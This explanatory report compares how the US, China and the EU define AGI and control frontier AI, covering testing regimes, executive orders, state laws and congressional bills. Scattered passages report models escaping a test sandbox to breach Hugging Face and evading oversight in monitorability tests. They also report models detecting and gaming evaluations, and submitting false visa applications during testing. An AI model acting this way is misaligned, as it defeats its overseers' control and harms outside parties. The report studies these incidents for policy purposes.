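# Competition among states to develop AGI: the American, Chinese and European approaches to controlling frontier systems

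## What AGI and frontier systems are, and what it means to control them

States are competing over who will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and who will set the rules for it. The United States and China are the main competitors, and almost all the leading developers (the organisations that train the models) work in one country or the other. The European Union has few developers but a large market. The three powers control the most capable systems differently. American federal agencies test new models by voluntary agreement with private companies. China requires public AI services to register before launch and steers its companies towards state goals. The EU imposes legal duties, chiefly through its AI Act of 2024.

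### Definitions of AGI

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a joint study by the research organisation RAND and the non-profit Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as "AI systems matching or exceeding humans at most economically useful cognitive work". This is the most useful definition for comparing states. "Most" allows for tasks at which the systems still fail, and "cognitive" excludes manual work.

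Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 defined AGI more bluntly, as a system "smart enough to do human work", and described it as one long-term goal among several. Both definitions measure AGI against human work, but the Chinese one doesn't specify how much of that work the system must do, or how well. On a loose reading, many systems already qualify. The evidence for this definition is also thin, because it comes from one analyst's summary of conversations at a conference.

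American companies define AGI differently. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matched people would not qualify, and Negele and colleagues think the definition arguably covers most physical labour too. Google DeepMind prefers a five-level scale to a single threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces an early definition to 1997, when a writer on international security described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

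Negele and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by the kind of work at which a system must match people. Some definitions require only AI research, because a system that can improve its successors might speed up everything else. Others require scientific research in general, all cognitive work, or all work, including physical work. Systems may well reach these thresholds in roughly that order, years apart, so two governments that both say they are pursuing AGI can mean quite different systems.

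The definition of AGI once had large financial consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the test changed. The wording in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. Under a 2023 agreement, which the press uncovered a year later, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

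Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed the term as marketing.

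Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two different objections to calling Astra AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may be right, but a system could fail at a few such things and still meet a definition based on doing "most" economically useful work. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argues that nobody can say whether Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement of it. Her objection is harder to answer because, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions that people now conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas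 of Google already counts those early models as AGI.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term "AGI". The EU regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is a much lower bar than AGI. Other rules apply to frontier systems.

### Frontier models and the terms around them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but it is difficult to specify which models qualify. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group with a co-lead from Cambridge, defines them by capability and sets no numerical threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the Centre on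 Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

That number measures training compute, the total count of additions, multiplications and similar steps that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips in Texas. If 100,000 chips each completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration), they would reach California's threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

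Regulators like compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a poor proxy for ability and gets worse with time. Negele and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, abilities that take 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵. That is well under the threshold, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model that the law didn't cover. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 25 times larger after the same two years, and models far behind the frontier would exceed the threshold. A definition by capability avoids both errors, but nobody knows for certain whether a model falls under it until someone has tested the model.

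A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, so they can control its use by refusing requests, logging them or cutting customers off. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. The developer has no such control over downloaded copies and cannot recall them.

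Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Testers might check whether the model can break into a secure network or help a novice make a biological weapon. Some do "red teaming", which means acting as an attacker and looking for ways around the safeguards. The World Internet Conference recommends that developers set danger thresholds in advance for risks whose consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, and that they keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down the system.

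The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because such tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. It also finds that reliable testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

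### Four meanings of control

A minister who promises to keep AI "under control" could mean any of four things. Suppose a private company trains a closed model called Heron, and its testers discover that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer networks.

Technical control means that Heron does what its operators intend and that they can stop it when it does not. The testers run Heron in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the outside. If Heron finds a route, technical control has failed, regardless of who owns the company or which government licensed it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and OpenAI called this decline in monitorability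 serious. In the extreme case, called loss of control, a system acts against its operators' intentions and they can neither stop nor correct it.

Even if Heron obeys perfectly, the company still has to decide who may use it, for what, and when. This is control of a product. OpenAI exercised it over Astra when it slowed the release to add safety tests, opened the model first to a limited set of organisations, and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported. A company loses most of this control if it publishes Heron's weights or if someone steals them.

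A government may want a say in those decisions. State control of the company is the power to make Heron's developer submit to tests, postpone the launch, or refuse or accept certain customers. States can exercise this power through instruments such as statutes, licences, procurement contracts and shareholdings, though a shareholding is neither necessary nor sufficient for directing a company. None of these instruments gives the state technical control, because a developer that follows every official order may still have built a system that nobody can steer.

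Finally, the government may care most about who else gets Heron. It can limit what rivals obtain through export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying chips, models or services to foreign users. The United States restricts exports of the advanced chips that a Chinese developer would need to train a model like Heron. China may come to restrict the models themselves. According to press reports in July 2026, which Graylin and colleagues discuss, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most capable models, although the heads of Chinese labs said that nobody had pressed them to close their weights. Export controls also depend on the developer's own control over who uses its model. Rivals with ordinary customer accounts can practise distillation, training a cheaper model on Heron's answers, unless the developer notices and shuts them out. Once Heron's weights are public,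 a government can no longer keep the model from rivals, though it can still restrict their access to chips.

### The state's two levers

Most debate about AI policy concerns the state's control of companies. CERRE also considers the state's influence over how concentrated private power is, and plots the two against each other.

The vertical axis shows direct state control. CERRE counts control as strong only where a government is both willing and able to intervene, because companies are equally free if it can't intervene or has credibly promised not to. The horizontal axis runs from dispersed private power on the left to concentrated private power on the right, and governments move along it mainly through competition law. Direct control and competition law interact, because a few large companies are easy to monitor but may capture the state, while many small ones are harder to monitor but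 weaker once the state works out where to intervene.

| | Dispersed private power | Concentrated private power |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state control | Companies serve the state's goals. China is here, and US federal policy is moving this way. | The state regulates powerful companies that stay separate from it. The EU's AI Act belongs here. |
| Weak state control | Many companies compete under lighter rules. CERRE wants the EU to move towards this corner. | A few powerful companies face little constraint. Many governments think this is the present position. |

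China's position reflects a planning system that uses private companies as instruments. CERRE dates the American move to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the federal government treats the whole chain from power stations to models as a national asset in a race with China. Judged by the AI Act alone, the EU sits in the upper right, but its competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest online platforms, move it to the left.

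The scheme is useful, but it uses "dispersed" in two senses. In the lower half of the table, the word means that there are many competitors. In China's case, CERRE concedes that large companies exist but calls their power dispersed because the state commands them, so China's position on one axis follows from its position on the other. The placement of the United States is even less certain. CERRE admits that the Action Plan could reflect the companies' capture of federal policy, in which case they would be directing the government. It prefers to read the plan as the government directing the companies, partly because the plan hardly mentions the leading ones. Neither axis covers technical control.

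Amazon and Microsoft, both members of CERRE, are among the organisations that gave the project support or input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. Their interest is clearest where CERRE argues that private power in AI is more contested than policymakers assume, and cites Amazon's Bedrock service as a sign that AI is becoming a commodity. But CERRE also recommends firm use of competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which the biggest cloud companies are unlikely to have requested.

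### Who builds frontier models, and where

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All have their headquarters in the United States, although Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London.

China's main developers trail the leading developers by months. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Baidu and ByteDance are in Beijing, MiniMax is in Shanghai and Tencent is in Shenzhen. Most are private companies, but DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. The field is shrinking. The Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. Chinese companies may also train their models in data centres outside China. Graylin and colleagues found that frontier training still relied largely on advanced Nvidia-class chips that Chinese companies access through partners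 abroad.

Mistral, in Paris, is Europe's only developer of comparable standing. In research that ended in November 2025, Negele and colleagues put European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. They estimated that Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent in the United States, and that EU start-ups attract 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI. Europe's strongest advantage is further up the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

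## The American approach: private developers and voluntary federal testing

The American government owns none of the companies that build American frontier models, and no federal statute requires them to test a model before releasing it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order through which Joe Biden had begun to oversee frontier developers, and over the next fourteen months the White House explained in a series of documents why it wanted nothing similar. Less than three months after the last document, it was asking developers to show their new models to an intelligence agency before release.

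### The case for leaving developers free

The argument for the American approach starts with speed. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance that private companies can win if officials do not hinder them. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has the same premise, that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. American developers lead Chinese ones by months, so a six-month approval process could use up the whole lead.

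Supporters also fear that lawmakers who act early will write the wrong rules, and that those rules will stay in force. The alternative, which Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls "try-first" in Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), is to let developers build and to regulate harms as they appear. Compute thresholds are a fair example of the danger, because better algorithms soon make them obsolete. Audit requirements are another example. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and finds that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Companies could not comply with a law that required such audits immediately.

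The administration believes that American leadership is itself good for safety. The White House's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) sets the goal that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Some country will be the first to build each dangerous ability. If it is the United States, the developer answers to American courts, can warn American defenders, and exports products with its safeguards built in. Americans can't count on any of this if a rival is first. The argument is a good one, but it depends on the leader using some of its lead for safety, because a developer that releases every model the day it is ready gives defenders no head start.

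In March 2026 the White House turned these ideas into a framework of requests to Congress. It wanted existing agencies, rather than a new regulator, to supervise AI in their own fields, alongside "industry-led standards", as the framework is quoted in Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. Congress would override state rules on AI development and stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general police powers, their zoning laws and control over their own use of AI. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, dismisses most of the document as "applause lights" that avoid the hard questions of implementation. The criticism is fair on frontier models, because relying on existing agencies leaves open which of them would examine a model whose dangers fall outside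 all their fields.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to break into computer systems. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

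A lead of that size leaves defenders little time. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that only a few companies then had access to the most capable hacking systems, and they had agreed to limits on their use. Other developers would build similar systems, and some would accept no limits. Criminals would then have the tools that defenders were using to find flaws. If those developers kept to the earlier trend, they would catch up with Mythos around November 2026.

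Anthropic had restrained itself without any law, much as advocates of self-regulation would predict, but advocates of regulation could point out that no law would have obliged a less cautious company to do the same. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement moved her to support federal legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The White House drafted an executive order, shelved it in May over fears that it would slow American companies down, and signed a revised version on 2 June.

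### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) has one section on frontier models. To see how it works, suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model from the previous section, decides to take part.

Heron first needs a way to identify dangerous models. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a benchmark, a classified set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the score above which a model counts as dangerous. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

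The developer may then ask whether Heron qualifies as a "covered frontier model", which it does if it scores above the threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others as needed. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does when federal agencies set standards. And an intelligence agency makes the decision, although one might have expected a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to do so.

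Once Heron is a covered model, its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. The period ends when the developer plans to release Heron to "other trusted partners", which comes before the public launch. If the developer wants banks and power companies to start using Heron on 1 October, it can give officials access from 1 September. The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has access, and it also helps choose the partners. The order sets no criteria for choosing them beyond the general aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

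The order sets no pass mark for models and gives the government no veto over them. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order does not specify what happens to a developer that does not participate. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this omission leaves agencies room to create incentives to take part.

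The denial had a legal reason as well as a political one. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. No statute clearly authorizes any agency to license AI models, so courts would probably have struck down an order claiming that power.

Other parts of the order dealt with the harm attackers could do with such models. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and agree on which to patch first. Agencies were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though the order created no new crimes.

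### Voluntary in name

The administration finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders could not find out which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a developer that takes part may also share its models with foreign governments. A British or European regulator would want to know whether such sharing is allowed.

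By then the government had shaped two releases. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited preview. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, Anthropic said on 26 June that the Commerce Department had cleared it to offer Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations.

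The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. The government decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, which are the functions of a licensing office even though the order denies creating one. The centre also argues that OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's treatment in mind. This is a plausible inference about motive, but OpenAI's own statement establishes only that the government asked and the company complied. Conner wrote both this analysis and the list of open questions, so they are not independent sources.

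Critics on the right reached the same conclusion independently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that events in June showed the order to be a de facto involuntary licensing regime, as its writer had called it when Trump signed it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, compares the risk with China's system, in which the government can veto AI products. If a company cannot earn revenue without the government's approval, officials can extract concessions, at first for good purposes and later perhaps over what a model may say. According to Stratfor, OpenAI itself opposed making such official review permanent, though it thought cooperating was the best route to wider access.

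These interventions have the effect of licensing but lack its usual legal form. Under an ordinary licensing law, the criteria are published, an official must reach a decision, and rejected applicants can appeal to a court. Washington's system has no published criteria or stated route of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. At present, it argues, a president could secretly approve one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have no way of finding out.

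The administration has since moved further from voluntary arrangements without asking Congress for a statute. On 29 September Trump met company leaders at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as self-regulation built on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also promised board oversight. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration did not explain how it would monitor the companies.

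Ten days later it took a harder line. Anthropic had discovered that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, one in May and the rest in August. In another incident, the Philadelphia police received a false homicide tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports the response of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the president's preferred term for AI. The force said that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional", but it specified no penalty. In early December it told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the Institute for Security and Technology is right about the state of auditing methods, those auditors will still have to work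 out how to do the audits when they are hired.

### The testing centre

The civilian agency with the most experience of testing frontier models has only a marginal role in this arrangement. Biden's administration founded the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's NIST in late 2023. The next year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", and presented it as industry's main point of contact in government. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre. It gives NIST a right to be consulted but leaves the decision to the NSA.

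ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's annual funding at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

The White House has also become more closely involved with the centre's staff. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Lutnick around April invited two White House officials to help run the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior staff members to the White House to report to them. A month later two former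 officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but both describe efforts to have the centre's staff report to the White House.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being near the president. Both could happen, but the reporting line matters less than the centre's decision to stop publishing its evaluations, which were the only part of federal testing that outsiders could read and dispute. In September 2025 it published a comparison in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones and were easier for attackers to hijack. By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking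 why. When ABC News reported the story in November, the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

### Binding law in California and New York

The binding rules for American frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

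A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed kinds of behavior, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include a summary of its risk assessments.

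Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering, for instance, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its own developer in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's false visa applications would probably not have qualified. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

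New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, and it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

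Neither statute requires a developer to obtain approval before release or to meet a particular safety standard. A company writes its own framework and must keep to it. But unlike the federal framework, the state laws give outsiders a public text to compare with the company's conduct, and they allow an official to sue. Other states are following. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois shortly before June 2026.

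### Who may override state law

The administration saw this activity as the problem. Trump's order of December 2025 instructed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also tied some federal broadband funding to states agreeing not to enforce laws that the administration considers onerous. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court must strike it down, or Congress must override it with a statute, which is known as pre-emption.

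The case for pre-emption is strongest for frontier models, which a developer trains once and sells everywhere. If fifty states each defined a reportable incident differently, developers would have more legal work without any model becoming safer, and the strictest large state would in effect set the rules for the rest. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains supporters' argument that a single federal baseline would reduce this fragmentation. So far, though, California and New York have written similar laws, and complying with both is only a modest burden.

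Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-emption before he persuaded Trahan. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two sponsors wrote that the country would govern AI and that the remaining question was whether Congress would build a clear national framework to do so.

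In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It used California's compute threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Developers would have had to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits, with requirements that varied by how much they had spent on AI over 36 months. Obernolte argued that the bill would protect people from catastrophe while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

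Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, pointed out that the bill would have overridden state law immediately and permanently, while the private market of auditors it relied on would take years to establish. In the meantime, neither the states nor the federal government would have had working rules on catastrophic risk. The group also objected that a developer could still decide for itself whether to release a dangerous model. Trahan has since revised the bill, though Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. The revision at least partly meets both objections by leaving stronger state laws in place and letting the government block dangerous models.

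### Three bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government stop a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, although in June it seemed that any federal bill would have to do so to pass.

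| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
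| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Official approval of each advanced model | Compliance with government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| Most distinctive feature | The lightest duties of the three | A full licensing system | Liability for unintended harm, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

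Critics accuse the administration of already making companies wait for permission. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. Companies would still have to wait, but a statute could set criteria and give them grounds to challenge a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before public release. Testing before internal use matters because the incidents with visa applications and the breach of Hugging Face in July both involved models under test. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, so the victim of a break-in by a runaway model could sue the company that built it. CAISI could also require developers to keep growth in their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim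 and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models improve their successors with no person directing the work.

The SAFE AI Act faces practical problems with timing and staffing. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If the president signed the bill in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. The draft would also put federal evaluators inside every leading developer, but the existing centre has $10 million a year, no permanent director and a history of departures. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on outside verifiers instead, but the supply of competent verifiers is just as uncertain.

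### Can anyone check the rules?

The American approach has worked faster than any of these bills would. Within four weeks of signing the order, the government had persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of a major model. The main objection is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it acted wisely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether each model meets it. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, or the agency misreads a result, no independent expert could notice. Without criteria for trusted partners, nobody can show that the government chose the wrong ones either.

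Voluntary participation doesn't remove the difficulty. Just Security, a legal journal, observes in its analysis of the order that companies often accept voluntary rules for self-interested reasons, and advises asking how the arrangement empowers both industry and the White House. A developer may gain official approval and early government customers, while officials may gain influence over a powerful company, so neither has much reason to complain publicly if the test is poor.

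Defenders of the system have good reasons for keeping the hacking benchmark secret. Publishing it would show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous. Developers could also train their models on it, deliberately or by accident, and scores would then measure familiarity with the questions, which is why secret tests are normal in this field. Classified testing also lets officials compare a model's abilities with real weaknesses in government networks, which no public auditor could see.

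The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. On this view, Washington is building the benchmark first, and Congress can attach duties to it later. Ropes & Gray expects something similar to happen without legislation, because voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become the standard of care that everyone must meet.

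These replies justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the framework itself. Attackers would learn nothing useful from the length of the review, the qualifications of a trusted partner, the procedure for disputing a designation, or the number of models the NSA has examined. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar division. Federally funded research centres that already hold security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the classified assessments, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres take no money from developers, which protects them from commercial pressure. But they depend for their contracts on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

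## The Chinese approach: registration before release and state direction

Since August 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the Chinese government before offering them to the public in mainland China. American developers, by contrast, can choose whether to take federal tests. The Chinese government also publishes many of the pass marks for registration. But officials designed the system mainly to control what chatbots write, and they are still deciding what to do about models that can break into computers or help someone make a weapon.

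### The case for development and security together

Chinese officials maintain that a country can have safety without giving up speed. In 2014 Xi Jinping described development as the foundation of security, and security as a precondition of development. Webster explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a key regulation on generative AI repeats the idea by committing the state to equal emphasis on both. Slow development is a security risk because China, if it fell behind in AI, would depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Poor security would also hold back development, since the government would have to restrict AI if it caused unrest or a disaster.

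In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called for open source and sharing, and also for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control". He compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop with both speed and stability. He also said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve.

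Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. Arcesati is unsure whether Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean by losing control, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Webster agrees that the word is broad but replies that the disasters those researchers fear are certainly among the things Xi wants to avoid.

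Officials also prefer narrow rules that they can revise quickly. China has separate regulations for recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, generative AI services and, since July 2026, AI companions. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, compares the draft companion rules of December 2025 with the final text of April 2026. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user was contemplating suicide. The final text requires companies only to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but it also bans virtual partners for minors. Four months is fast for a regulation, though most of the changes loosened the requirements on companies. The reasoning resembles the American case for letting developers try first,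 although Chinese developers must register beforehand.

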